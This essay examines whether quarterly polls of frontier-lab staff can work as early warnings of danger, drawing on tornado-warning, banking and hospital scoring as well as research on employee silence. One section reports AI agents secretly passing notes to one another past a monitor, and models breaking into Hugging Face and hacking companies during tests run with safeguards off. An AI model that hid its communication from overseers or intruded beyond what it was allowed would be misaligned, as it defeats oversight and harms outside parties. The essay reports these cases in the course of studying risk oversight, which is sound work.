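# Employee concern inside AI labs as an early warning signal

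## What the question asks and how a warning signal is scored

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their employees can often see trouble with a model before regulators, customers or the public do. Suppose one lab polled its staff every quarter on how much they feared that its work would cause serious harm, and one quarter the worry rose sharply. The lab's board, or a regulator who saw the same figures, might infer that danger had risen and there was still time to act. But the worry might also have risen only because the staff had all read the same alarming article.

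There are few such companies. The chairs who drafted the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, assumed that its duties would apply to about 5 to 15 of them. But the labs are no longer small. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), which cites the company's registration filing. Many of these employees are not researchers. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) describes sales and contract work alongside the engineering. A company-wide average therefore includes both people who train the models and people who sell them.

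### Three kinds of concern

Employees who tell a pollster that they are worried may mean different things. One engineer is worried about a specific fault, such as a route to the open internet from the sealed environment for testing a new model. Another cannot name a fault but thinks the company makes bad decisions, such as repeatedly shortening safety tests to meet launch dates. A third has no complaint about the employer but believes that AI as a whole is heading somewhere terrible.

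Later events at a company can confirm an employee's concern about a fault or about bad decisions. If the concern is that a system has a route to the internet, someone can look for it. Bad decision-making takes longer to show, but it can be seen in incidents, broken commitments and withdrawn releases. Fear about the direction of AI is much harder to check, because hardly any event at one lab in one quarter could confirm or refute it. It may also rise at every lab at once because a competitor published something startling. The fear may still be right, and it may matter more than the other two concerns, but it tells a board little about whether this company is in more danger this quarter than last.

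*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) reports staff fears that include distrust of executives and doubt that anyone should train new models. A poll with the single question "how worried are you?" would combine all these different concerns into one number.

### Five conditions, and a response

The step from rising worry to rising danger holds only if five things are true.

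1. Knowledge: somebody on the staff knows something that bears on the danger. Being in the building is not enough, least of all at a company where, as Wilmers and colleagues found, AI agents by August 2026 worked six hours for every hour an employee worked.
2. Validity: their worry tracks the danger, and not the news, the share price or a quarrel about office space.
3. Voice: they tell someone who could act, or at least answer the poll honestly.
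4. Faithful measurement: the instrument records what they express, without losing the few informed answers among thousands of uninformed ones.
5. Discrimination: the reading before trouble differs from the reading at other times.

Losses along this path compound. Suppose, using invented figures, that somebody knows of the danger in 80% of dangerous quarters, the knowledge turns into worry in 80% of those, the worried person speaks in 80% of those, and the instrument detects 80% of the remaining cases. The signal then sounds in 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%, of dangerous quarters. If it also sounds in 41% of safe quarters, it can't distinguish the two.

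A signal that meets all five conditions is still useless if nobody responds. Doctors distinguish between failing to detect a complication and failing to treat it, as *Initiatives to detect and prevent death from perioperative deterioration* explains for surgical patients. Hospitals have widely adopted rapid response teams and early warning scores, which combine readings such as pulse and breathing rate, but *Comparing Continuous with Periodic Vital Sign Scoring for Clinical Deterioration* calls the evidence that they work inconclusive.

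The European Commission's chapter gives examples of a healthy risk culture, including anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and internal reports that the company acts on appropriately. The surveys would measure whether staff feel able to speak, which is the voice condition, but not how worried they are.

### The scoring measures

Scoring a warning signal means comparing it with what happened afterwards, here quarter by quarter. The hit rate, or sensitivity, is the share of dangerous quarters in which the signal sounds. The false alarm rate is the share of safe quarters in which it sounds. The base rate is the share of all quarters that are dangerous. Predictive value is the share of alarms that are followed by real danger, and lead time is the time between the signal and the harm in which someone can still act.

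All of these depend on what counts as a dangerous quarter. The Commission's chapter provides a starting list in its deadlines for reporting serious incidents: two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach (including the theft or escape of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model), ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. It also defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. If a lab inspects after an alarm and fixes the fault before it causes harm, a careless scorer will record the alarm as false. Counting near misses corrects some of these errors.

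Tornado forecasters do not have this difficulty, since a warning does not stop a tornado, and they have scored their warnings for years. *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service* (Bewley, Brinson and colleagues, 2025) sets out the US service's three goals. Warnings should cover at least 72% of a tornado's path on average, the mean lead time should be at least 13 minutes, and no more than 71% of warnings should turn out false. The last measure is the false alarm *ratio*, the share of warnings that no tornado follows. It is easy to confuse with the false alarm *rate*, which is the share of safe periods in which a warning was issued. Predictive value is 100% minus the ratio, so a working public warning service treats a predictive value of 29% as good enough.

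After the tornado outbreaks of spring 2011, as forecasters tried to cut false alarms, the service mostly met its false alarm goal but stopped meeting its goals for detection and lead time. Bewley and colleagues could not establish the cause, but the research they cite is consistent with forecasters demanding stronger evidence before issuing a warning. They would then have issued fewer warnings, missed more tornadoes and given people less notice.

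A staff poll produces a percentage, and somebody has to decide what percentage should trigger an alarm. A lower threshold catches more dangerous quarters but also raises more false alarms in safe ones. Statisticians plot the hit rate against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold and call the result a ROC curve. The area under it is 0.5 for a signal no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. Drehmann and Juselius (2012), in *Improving EWIs for banking crises*, recommend using that area to compare signals when nobody can agree on how much harm a missed crisis or a false alarm does.

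Lead time needs to be defined in advance, or it can make a warning look better than it was. In December 2022, a tornado near Dallas had been on the ground for seven minutes when the warning came. Its official lead time was still 2.65 minutes, because the weather service averages over every minute a tornado lasts, and people further along the path did get some notice.

The lead time a warning needs depends on the response to it. Drehmann and Juselius want a warning of a banking crisis at least a year ahead, because banks need that long to build up capital, but not more than about five years ahead, because political support for restraint weakens during a boom. A quarterly poll adds its own delay, because a fault that appears the day after one poll can't show up in the results for three months. Hospital wards face a shorter delay of the same kind, since they typically score patients' vital signs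 no more than once every eight hours. *Comparing Continuous with Periodic Vital Sign Scoring* reports that even perfect compliance generally yields only last-moment warnings.

### A worked example

Every number in this example is invented. A lab's poll has a hit rate of 80% and gives false alarms in 10% of safe quarters, and danger is present in 1 quarter of 50. The predictive value is

(0.80 × 0.02) / (0.80 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.98) = 0.016 / (0.016 + 0.098) ≈ 14%.

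If only the base rate changes, so that there is danger in one quarter in five, the same poll has a predictive value of about 67%. Counting over 500 imaginary quarters makes it easier to see why.

| Out of 500 quarters | Danger in 1 of 50 | Danger in 1 of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous quarters | 10 | 100 |
| of which with an alarm | 8 | 80 |
| Safe quarters | 490 | 400 |
| of which with an alarm | 49 | 40 |
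| Share of alarms that are real | 8 of 57, about 14% | 80 of 120, about 67% |
| Danger when there is no alarm | 2 of 443, about 0.5% | 20 of 380, about 5% |

When danger is rare, there are so many safe quarters that even a low false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than correct warnings. This effect is well known in medicine. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care* describes a test with 90% sensitivity that wrongly flags 20% of healthy people. A positive result is right 82% of the time when half the population has the disease, but only 19% of the time when one person in twenty does. People often get this wrong, usually by confusing the hit rate with the predictive value. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* illustrates the mistake with prostate cancer. About 86% of men with the disease test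 positive, but that does not mean a man who tests positive almost certainly has it.

The board in the opening question can therefore infer something, but less than the phrase "80% hit rate" suggests. An alarm raises the probability of danger from 2% to 14%, which still leaves odds of about six to one that nothing is wrong. If there is no alarm, the probability falls to about half a percent.

All of this assumes a base rate, and nobody knows the base rate for frontier labs. Suppose two directors agree on how accurate the poll is, but one starts from a base rate of 1 in 50 and the other from 1 in 5. The first will read an alarm as probably a mistake, and the second will read the same alarm as probably an emergency. Better polling alone will not settle their disagreement, because it is about how dangerous the company was before the poll. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*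 treats sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy people whom a test correctly clears) as essentially stable properties of a test. A poll's sensitivity may drift, however, because employees can find out what the company did with their last answers and change the next ones.

### When a weak alarm is worth acting on

An alarm that is wrong six times out of seven may still be useful, depending on what the board would do about it. In the simple model that Drehmann and Juselius use for bank regulators, a response is worthwhile when its cost is lower than the probability of a crisis multiplied by the loss the response would prevent. In the published version of their paper, *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises* (2013), they also judge indicators by the decision a policymaker has to make with them.

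In the earlier example, assume for illustration that the danger, if real, will cost $1 billion. An outside inspection costs $20 million and would avert half the loss, while halting the project for the quarter costs $200 million and would avert 90% of it. Before any alarm, the probability of danger is 2%, so the inspection would avert an expected $10 million, which is less than it costs. An alarm raises the probability to 14%. The inspection then averts an expected $70 million, so the board should order it, but the halt averts only $126 million, so the board should not order that. The poll is useful here because its result changes whether the board should inspect. At a predictive value of 67%, the halt becomes the better choice, since it averts about $267 million more than the inspection for an extra $180 million.

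The conclusion depends on the size of the possible loss, so people who fear catastrophe will reach a different one from people who do not. If the 14% alarm, the costs and the shares averted stay the same, the halt beats the inspection once the possible loss passes roughly $3 billion. Above roughly $100 billion, the halt is worth its cost even in a quarter when the poll is quiet, so someone who believes the stakes are that high does not need the poll to decide whether to halt. The poll can change that decision only when the possible loss is between those two amounts.

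A related result in Drehmann and Juselius bears on where to set the alarm. Let *p* be the base rate, *C* the cost of a response and *A* the loss it would avert if the danger is real. The best threshold is the point on the ROC curve where the slope equals

((1 − *p*) / *p*) × *C* / (*A* − *C*).

This figure is about 2 for the $20 million inspection, so the board should keep lowering the threshold as long as each extra percentage point of false alarms adds at least two percentage points of hits. For the halt, compared with doing nothing, the figure is 14. One poll can therefore sensibly have two trigger levels, a low one for sending in inspectors and a much higher one for stopping work.

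### Level against change

If employee worry were high in 95% of dangerous quarters, it would have an excellent hit rate. But if it were also high in 90% of safe quarters, a high reading would raise the probability of danger only from 2% to 2.1%. Employees who are always frightened may be right to be, but their fear gives a board almost no help in judging when the danger is greatest.

The US government had this problem with its colour-coded terrorism alert. According to the Homeland Security Advisory Council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009*, a task force had concluded that officials could raise the alert but had no real system for lowering it. One member complained that New York and Washington had been in "permanent orange" since the 2001 attacks, which undermined the meaning of the status. The chair replied that most of the country was still at yellow. In 2011 the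 government replaced the colours with specific alerts that expire after two weeks unless officials renew them. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Coming soon on Facebook and Twitter*, a member of Congress said many people had "basically tuned out" the old alerts.

Drehmann and Juselius point out that a regulator with an uninformative signal should either act in every period or never, and that acting in every period amounts to setting a minimum standard. By the same reasoning, if a lab's staff have been alarmed for three years without a break, their concern might justify permanent limits on what the lab does, but it cannot show that the current quarter is more dangerous than the others.

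A change in employee concern is often more useful than its level because it compares each workforce with its own past. Some labs recruit people who were already anxious about AI, so comparing one of them with a more cheerful lab mostly measures recruitment. Comparing this quarter's figure with the same lab's usual figure removes that effect. The best of the older banking indicators in the study by Drehmann and Juselius works in this way. It measures how far total credit, as a share of the economy, stands above its long-term trend, and it performed well even five years before a crisis. Hospital research had been slow to look at change. *Trends in the national early warning score are associated with subsequent mortality*, a study of 11,331 ward patients, notes that nearly all earlier work had used a single set of readings. It found that the direction in which a patient's score moved was associated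 with later death. Brekke, Puntervoll and colleagues (2019), in *The value of vital sign trends in predicting and monitoring clinical deterioration*, had written that changes before deterioration were well documented but that it was unclear how best to monitor and interpret them.

Changes are not always the better signal. Economic growth is itself a change, and Drehmann and Juselius found it altogether unreliable as a warning of banking crises. They also want signals that persist, since policymakers tend to watch for a while before they act. Quarterly changes in a poll may well reverse from one quarter to the next, so a jump that holds for two or three quarters deserves more weight than a single spike, though waiting to confirm it reduces the lead time.

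The average can also move when nobody has changed their mind. Suppose 40% of a company's 1,000 employees are worried. If the company hires 1,000 more people, of whom 20% are worried, the average drops to 30%. This could happen at fast-growing labs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) quotes an investor who puts median tenure at Anthropic at roughly nine months. That is one outsider's estimate, but if it is roughly right, about half of the people answering a poll today were not there for the poll a year ago. Distinguishing changes in opinion from changes in staff requires tracking the same people's answers from one quarter to the next.

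### Why disasters alone cannot supply the score

The usual argument for listening to worried employees starts with a catastrophe and looks back at the warnings that came before it. Engineers warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, but managers went ahead, and seven people died. Bank supervisors reason similarly. The ECB's *Draft guide on governance and risk culture* (2024) holds that the financial crisis and individual bank failures have shown that weak governance and risk culture can often be seen as early warning signals.

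Both may be right, but this kind of evidence bears on only one of the measures. Suppose an investigator collects ten disasters and finds that employees had been alarmed before eight of them. That suggests a hit rate of 80%. The false alarm rate is still unknown, because the investigator has not looked at any quarters in which nothing went wrong. If employees were alarmed in 10% of those quarters, the signal is the useful one from the worked example, but if they were alarmed in 80%, an alarm does not change the probability of danger. Even the 80% hit rate is probably too high, since investigators search old emails for warnings much harder after a disaster than after an uneventful quarter.

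The remedy is to count the calm periods too. The tornado service computes its false alarm ratio over every warning it issues, whether or not a tornado followed. Drehmann and Juselius tested their indicators on quarterly data from 27 economies that covered quiet years as well as 25 crises.

Polling ten frontier labs every quarter for five years would produce 200 readings. If 1 quarter in 50 were dangerous, four of those readings would come from dangerous quarters. If the poll caught three of the four, the 95% confidence interval for its hit rate would run from about 19% to 99%. The 196 readings from safe quarters would be enough to estimate a false alarm rate of 10% to within about five percentage points. A lab that began polling now could therefore learn its false alarm rate fairly soon, but would need many years to learn its hit rate.

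## What lab staff can see, and what else shapes their worry

A poll of lab staff can warn of danger only if some of them know about it and their worry depends on what they know. Staff at frontier labs know a good deal that outsiders don't. They also have beliefs from before they joined, colleagues they tend to agree with, and often a financial stake in the company. Any of these can change a poll's results even when the danger has not changed.

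### What insiders see

Lab staff's most obvious advantage is access to models the public has never used. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including 11 current or former staff of frontier labs. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the systems best at coding and AI research for their own use. The most common reasons they gave were competitive advantage and a shortage of computing power. If they are right, the gap between what staff and outsiders know will widen.

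Staff also know how the models run inside the company. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters in September 2026 that models inside the labs often run without much safety testing and without internal safeguards (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Chan does not speak for a lab and did not point to a specific case, but the companies have confirmed parts of what he described. OpenAI said it had intentionally left safeguards off during a test in which its agents broke into another AI company, Hugging Face. Anthropic said its Claude models were running without the monitoring it uses on public versions when they hacked three companies during testing. Whoever set up those tests presumably knew beforehand that the safeguards were missing, while customers and regulators had to wait for the disclosures.

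Staff can know that the safeguards are off without knowing that a model is taking advantage. OpenAI's agents had passed notes to one another for months before the Hugging Face break-in, and according to Gioino the company's monitoring failed to flag this. If no employee noticed either, a poll that spring would have shown no worry about the notes, even if everyone had answered honestly. It might still have shown that some engineers were uneasy about running capable agents with the safeguards off. When nobody has noticed the misbehavior, a poll can probably detect only worry about the conditions that allow it.

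Other inside knowledge is more ordinary. An employee may know that a model failed a test twice before it passed, that the company moved the launch date up without changing the testing plan, or that a manager overruled the one person who objected. Outsiders usually see only the evaluations that companies publish at the end, and Chan suspects that even these have not always matched how the companies use their models.

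### How few people see it

Hardly anyone sees all of this at once. A safety researcher may know that a model failed a test, a security engineer may know that it reached a server it should not have, and a salesperson may know that the company has promised it to a customer by Friday. Each might be mildly worried. Someone who knew all three facts would be very worried, but possibly no one at the lab knows all three.

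Averaging across a whole company makes a warning from a small group even harder to detect. Suppose that 60 people at a company of 5,300, about Anthropic's size in September 2026, learn of a serious test failure. The share of them who are worried rises from 30% to 90%, while everyone else stays at 30%. The company-wide figure rises only from 30% to 30.7%. Now suppose that no test failed, but a frightening article makes another 5% of the whole workforce worried. The figure rises by five points, about seven times as much. Breaking the results down by team would reveal the rise among the 60, provided that they mostly work together.

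An earlier survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), shows the same effect in real answers. It asked 111 AI experts how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5, that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI. The average was 3.13, close to neutral, but safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. The safety researchers were only 9% of the sample, so they barely affected the average. Because they were so few, and most came from one fellowship programme, the true size of the gap is uncertain.

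Greater knowledge may not explain why safety researchers worry more. Field did find that the least concerned experts were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts such as instrumental convergence, the idea that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue common sub-goals like self-preservation. But people who already fear AI have more reason to read about AI safety, and the most concerned experts were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning. Familiarity with these concepts also differs from direct experience: a member of the safety team may know only the arguments for danger, while an engineer who has never heard of instrumental convergence may have watched a test fail.

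### Who joins, and what they believed already

Most of the current lab staff Field and colleagues interviewed saw a clear path to AI that automates AI research, whereas academics more often saw fundamental obstacles. One former lab researcher attributed the difference to experience, saying that people inside had heard the arguments for why progress would stop and watched them turn out false. But people who already expected a clear path may also have been the ones who applied. Lab researchers said that "deep believers" often leave academia for the labs. Both explanations fit the interviews equally well. Testing them would require recording what recruits believe on their first day and asking them again later.

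The usual level of worry at a lab depends partly on whom its reputation attracts, and this selection can push worry in either direction. People who are sure that frontier AI will end in catastrophe mostly stay away, except from labs where they think they can make the technology safer, while those who think it is all hype have little reason to join beyond the salary.

### Colleagues, money and the news

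Some of the best evidence on what sways a technology company's staff comes from Google, which ran prediction markets for its employees. Employees traded contracts that paid out if an event happened, so the price served as a forecast. In *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows*, Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2008) found that the forecasts leaned towards optimism, especially on days when Google's shares were rising. New hires also leaned towards optimism. Employees who sat within a few feet of one another made strongly correlated trades.

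That last result matters a great deal for a poll, because people who copy one another's opinions do not count as separate witnesses. If every pair of answers among *n* people has a correlation of ρ, the average is only as reliable as one from

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent people. With 100 engineers and an invented correlation of 0.2, that comes to about five. Still, agreement between neighbours is not always a defect. People who sit together often work together, and they may all be worried because they all saw the same thing. The way to find out is to ask them what they saw.

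Workplaces also differ in which views people can voice without losing respect. Interviewees at the labs told Field and colleagues that their leaders encouraged talk about AI improving itself. A PhD student said that academics who raised such ideas risked being seen as crackpots. If these accounts are right, lab staff state more worry than academics partly because they are freer to voice it.

Money probably also pushes employees' stated concern both up and down. Employees whose shares would fall if the company paused a project have a motive to find reasons not to worry, and those who fear retaliation may hide their worry. Insiders can also fail to see a danger, as many in finance did before the housing crash, even with their own savings at risk. The more sceptical interviewees pointed out that labs gain from exaggerating what their systems can do, because they depend on investors. Warnings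 that a system is dangerous can serve this purpose because they imply that it is powerful.

Staff judgment can still be useful. In *Corporate prediction markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2010) found that prediction markets at Google, Ford and an unnamed materials company beat the companies' own expert forecasts, cutting the average squared error by up to 25%. The markets' biases generally shrank over time, as experienced traders bet against them. However, staff who answer a quarterly question about worry don't find out whether they were right, as those traders did.

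The effect of news is less clear. Field notes that the release of ChatGPT changed how researchers saw progress towards human-level AI, but long-run opinions seem to move slowly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts) rated AI's likely impact by 2040 twice, nine months apart, on a ten-level scale. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and 74% of all participants stayed within one level of their first answer. The question was about importance rather than danger, and nine months is too long a gap to catch a spike in worry that fades in a fortnight. Still, the result suggests that a poll about AI in general might hardly move when one company's situation gets worse.

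### What the wording does

Two large surveys of AI researchers appear to contradict each other on extinction. In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (University College London, 2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked an open question about the one thing that most worried each respondent, and about 3% named existential risk. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, and half of the respondents said 5% or more.

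| | O'Donovan and colleagues | Grace and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fieldwork | 20 June to 22 July 2024 | October 2023 |
| Invited | 99,516 authors of AI papers in an online repository | About 20,000 authors from six leading AI venues |
| Analysed | 4,260 | 2,778 |
| Payment | None | $50 |
| Type of question | Open: the one greatest worry | A probability |
| Result | 3.4% named existential risk | Median of 5% or 10%, depending on the version |

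A researcher can consistently put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, notes that open questions in general tend to pick up the threats that come to mind first. We therefore can't conclude from the 3% that the other 97% dismiss extinction, or from the 5% that researchers spend much time worrying about it. Comparing the two results also doesn't isolate the effect of question wording, because the two teams asked different people in different years.

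The 3% figure for existential risk also depends on how the London team sorted the answers. The team read 3,718 replies and coded them by hand, giving each up to three codes. Malicious use was the most common concern, at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. Existential risk had its own category, separate from "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%). The three together would reach at most 8.4%, just behind misinformation at 8.8%. Karanam, who did most of the coding, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that it involved subjective judgment. Among researchers who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not.

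Both surveys had low response rates, so the people who answered may not represent those invited. O'Donovan and colleagues report a rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who began the questionnaire, and the answers they analysed came from about 4% of the people they invited. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the probability survey, written by the survey's leader, Katja Grace, gives a response rate of 15%. Some researchers object more to that survey's questions than to its sample. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, said that most respondents were probably not doing a careful risk analysis. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam regretted taking part because the questions named no mechanism by which extinction would happen. Grace replied that at least one survey ought to ask whether researchers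 take the possibility seriously.

To show that worried people were not overrepresented in the survey, AI Impacts looked separately at respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5%. This is a good answer to the charge of bias, but it makes the number less useful as a warning, because if people who have barely considered the matter give the same figure as everyone else, the figure can't owe much to inside knowledge. It has also hardly changed, with a median of at least 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Grace does not present the answers as reliable forecasts, but she rightly says they refute the idea that nobody who works in AI is concerned.

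A much cleaner test of wording used college graduates, not AI experts. When asked for a percentage, they gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, the researchers listed some rare events, such as death by lightning at 1 in 300,000, before asking for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million. AI Impacts objects that researchers have seen this effect only once, and that the new format is not necessarily more accurate. The lightning example may itself have lowered the answers. Even so, a lab that changed its question between two quarters could cause a swing in the answers far larger than any real change in danger. Wording should matter less in questions about something an employee has seen, such as a skipped test, because the employee has a fact to report.

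### Whether experts foresee rare harms

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 169 subject experts and superforecasters predicted threats from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. The experts put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the superforecasters at 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, barely changed either group's forecasts. The participants most concerned about AI also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk. If lab staff assume that their colleagues share their fears, they may be making a similar mistake.

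The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of 172 questions that the organisers could score by 2025. The experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both easily beat a sample of the educated public. Individually, though, they failed to beat a simple forecast of no change. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy a good deal. Accuracy on these short-run questions had almost no correlation with views on long-run risk, so we cannot use the scores to judge which side is right about extinction.

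The no-change rule did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. Similarly, if one quarter in 50 at a lab is dangerous, a forecaster who says "safe" every time will be right 98% of the time and will never give a warning. We can therefore learn little from the tournament so far about how well experts foresee rare harms, because so few have occurred.

Closeness to the subject seems to have helped the experts forecast AI progress. Across four AI benchmarks, they had given an average probability of 24.6% to what actually happened, and the superforecasters 9.7%. Both groups were too cautious. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that most of its panel's forecasts also fell far short of lab leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. In spring 2026 the panel's median expert expected that the best AI model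 at the end of the year would complete software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours, with 80% reliability. Before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. This is a reason to take insiders seriously when they say that progress is fast, but nobody has scored their predictions about whether a particular model is about to cause harm.

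### What closeness costs

O'Donovan and colleagues cite a theory from the sociology of technology that the people nearest to a technology are less certain about it than those one step removed, and they think their survey supports it. The interviews by Field and colleagues suggest the opposite, since the lab researchers were more certain about the path ahead than the academics were. Neither study settles the question, because about 77% of the London respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and so were close to machine learning but not to the unreleased models, while Field and colleagues interviewed only seven current lab employees.

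People also get used to risks that haven't yet caused harm. If each run of a model with its safeguards off has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a serious incident, the chance of 100 runs without one is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. An engineer who has seen 100 clean runs will probably feel safe and say so in a poll, but that record is quite weak evidence that the practice is safe. It would take about 300 runs for the chance of a clean record to fall to 5%. By then the lab may well have moved on to a more capable model, for which the old record is weaker evidence.

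## Why worried employees stay silent

An engineer who sees a test fail and worries about it may still not tell anyone who could act. Researchers call deliberately withholding a concern *silence* and raising it *voice*. Silence is hard to study because it looks the same to a manager as having nothing to report. Most of what researchers know about it comes from asking people afterwards what they did not say.

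### What employees hold back

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees who were also part-time MBA students at a big-city university. They worked in industries such as consulting, financial services and advertising. Thirty-four of them (85%) had at least once felt unable to tell someone above them about an issue they thought important. Only about half said they generally felt comfortable speaking up.

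The 85% figure counts everyone who had ever kept quiet about a concern, so a person who raised 49 concerns and withheld one counts the same as a person who withheld all 50. The study shows that silence is common among educated office workers, but it doesn't measure what share of concerns a company never hears, which is what a warning signal depends on.

Interviewees most often kept quiet about a colleague's or supervisor's competence or performance, with 37.5% withholding such a concern. At a frontier lab, an engineer can report a badly configured server without accusing anybody, but reporting that managers keep shortening safety tests means telling either those managers or someone above them. Staff will therefore probably report technical faults more readily than bad decisions, even when the decisions are more dangerous.

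Milliken and colleagues found that interviewees most often stayed silent because they feared being seen negatively, rather than being dismissed. They thought a negative image would damage relationships they valued. The third most common reason was the belief that speaking up would make no difference.

### How silence spreads

*Organizational Silence* (Morrison and Milliken, 2000), an earlier theoretical paper, argued that silence is often a feature of a whole organisation. Some managers dislike bad news, think they know best, and believe employees are mostly self-interested. Such managers tend to keep decisions at the top and create few ways for criticism to reach them. Employees talk to each other and come to agree that speaking up is pointless or dangerous, even if they have never tried it themselves.

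If a shared climate influences whether employees speak up, the size of a workforce is a weaker reason to trust that someone will raise the alarm. Suppose ten people know about a fault and each has a 50% chance of speaking. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten stay silent is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. If the climate leads them all to speak or all to stay silent, that chance is 50%.

These employees may still talk to one another, so a danger can be common knowledge among a lab's engineers even if the board has heard nothing about it. Morrison and Milliken's *Sounds of Silence* retells the story of the emperor's new clothes with a chief executive as the emperor. The staff can all see that he is naked and discuss it behind closed doors, but only the foolish or naive mention it in public.

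Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, looked at the beliefs that employees bring to the decision. Over four studies, which began with interviews at a multinational company, they identified five unspoken rules about when speaking up is risky or out of place:

- The boss probably feels attached to the current way of working and will take criticism of it personally.
- Nobody should raise a problem without solid data or a solution.
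- Nobody should go over the boss's head.
- Nobody should embarrass the boss in front of others.
- Speaking up harms a career.

Employees who held these beliefs about speaking up more strongly also reported staying silent more. People can act on such beliefs without ever having seen anyone punished for speaking up. Many staff at a fast-growing lab learned their habits at a previous employer, so new recruits may stay silent as if the lab had retaliated against someone, even if it never has.

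Supervisors can reduce employees' silence to some extent. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don’t Speak Up* describes three studies by Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan: a laboratory experiment, a survey of healthcare workers and a survey of employees across many industries. Feeling powerless was one of the main causes of silence. According to IEDP's *Why Don’t Employees Speak-Up?*, feeling powerless had a much smaller effect on employees who thought their supervisor was open to input.

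### Fear, futility and self-doubt

Employee concern can still work as a warning signal if the share of worried employees who stay silent is constant. Suppose 100 employees have a serious concern in a safe quarter and 200 have one in a dangerous quarter, and 70% of them keep quiet each time. The company hears 30 concerns in the safe quarter and 60 in the dangerous one. These counts are smaller and noisier, but they still double when the number of worried employees doubles. The signal fails when employees' willingness to speak changes along with the danger or for unrelated reasons. How that willingness changes depends on why employees stay silent.

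Fear is the most damaging reason for silence because it may grow with the danger. A small fault takes an afternoon to fix. A fault that would delay a flagship model costs the company a great deal of money, and the person who reports it can expect more hostility. Suppose 100 employees are worried in a safe quarter and 200 in a dangerous one. If the share who speak falls from 30% to 15%, the company hears 30 concerns both times. If it falls to 10%, the company hears only 20, and safety appears to have improved. Greater danger could also make people more willing to speak, since some will take a personal risk only when the stakes justify it. No study of lab staff has established which tendency is stronger. Anonymity addresses fear more directly than it addresses the other reasons for silence, provided that staff believe they are anonymous.

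Futility silences employees more slowly than fear does. An employee raises a problem, nothing happens, and eventually the employee stops raising it. If 40 people report a fault and a quarter of those still reporting give up every three months that nothing is done, only about 17 are still reporting after nine months. The fault is as dangerous as before, but the falling count would make it look as if the company was fixing it. Anonymity does not help here, because these employees are not afraid. They need to see that someone acted on the last report, or to hear a convincing reason why nobody did. A drop in the number of employees who answer polls may be an early sign of futility.

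Other employees stay silent because they doubt their own judgement. They have noticed something odd but assume that it is harmless, that someone more senior already knows, or that they need proof before they take up anyone's time. Their silence prevents many false alarms, but it also withholds weak evidence that would be useful when combined.

Suppose three employees each notice a different oddity, and each oddity is twice as likely in a dangerous quarter as in a safe one. If 1 in 50 quarters is dangerous, one oddity raises the probability of danger only from 2% to about 4%, so each employee can reasonably think it is probably nothing. If the three oddities are independent, together they raise the probability to 14%, the same as the alarm in the earlier worked example, which justified an outside inspection. If all three employees stay silent, the company misses this warning even though none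 of them was afraid or misjudged the evidence. Asking staff what they have seen, instead of how worried they are, would recover more of this evidence, because an employee can describe an oddity without deciding that it is dangerous.

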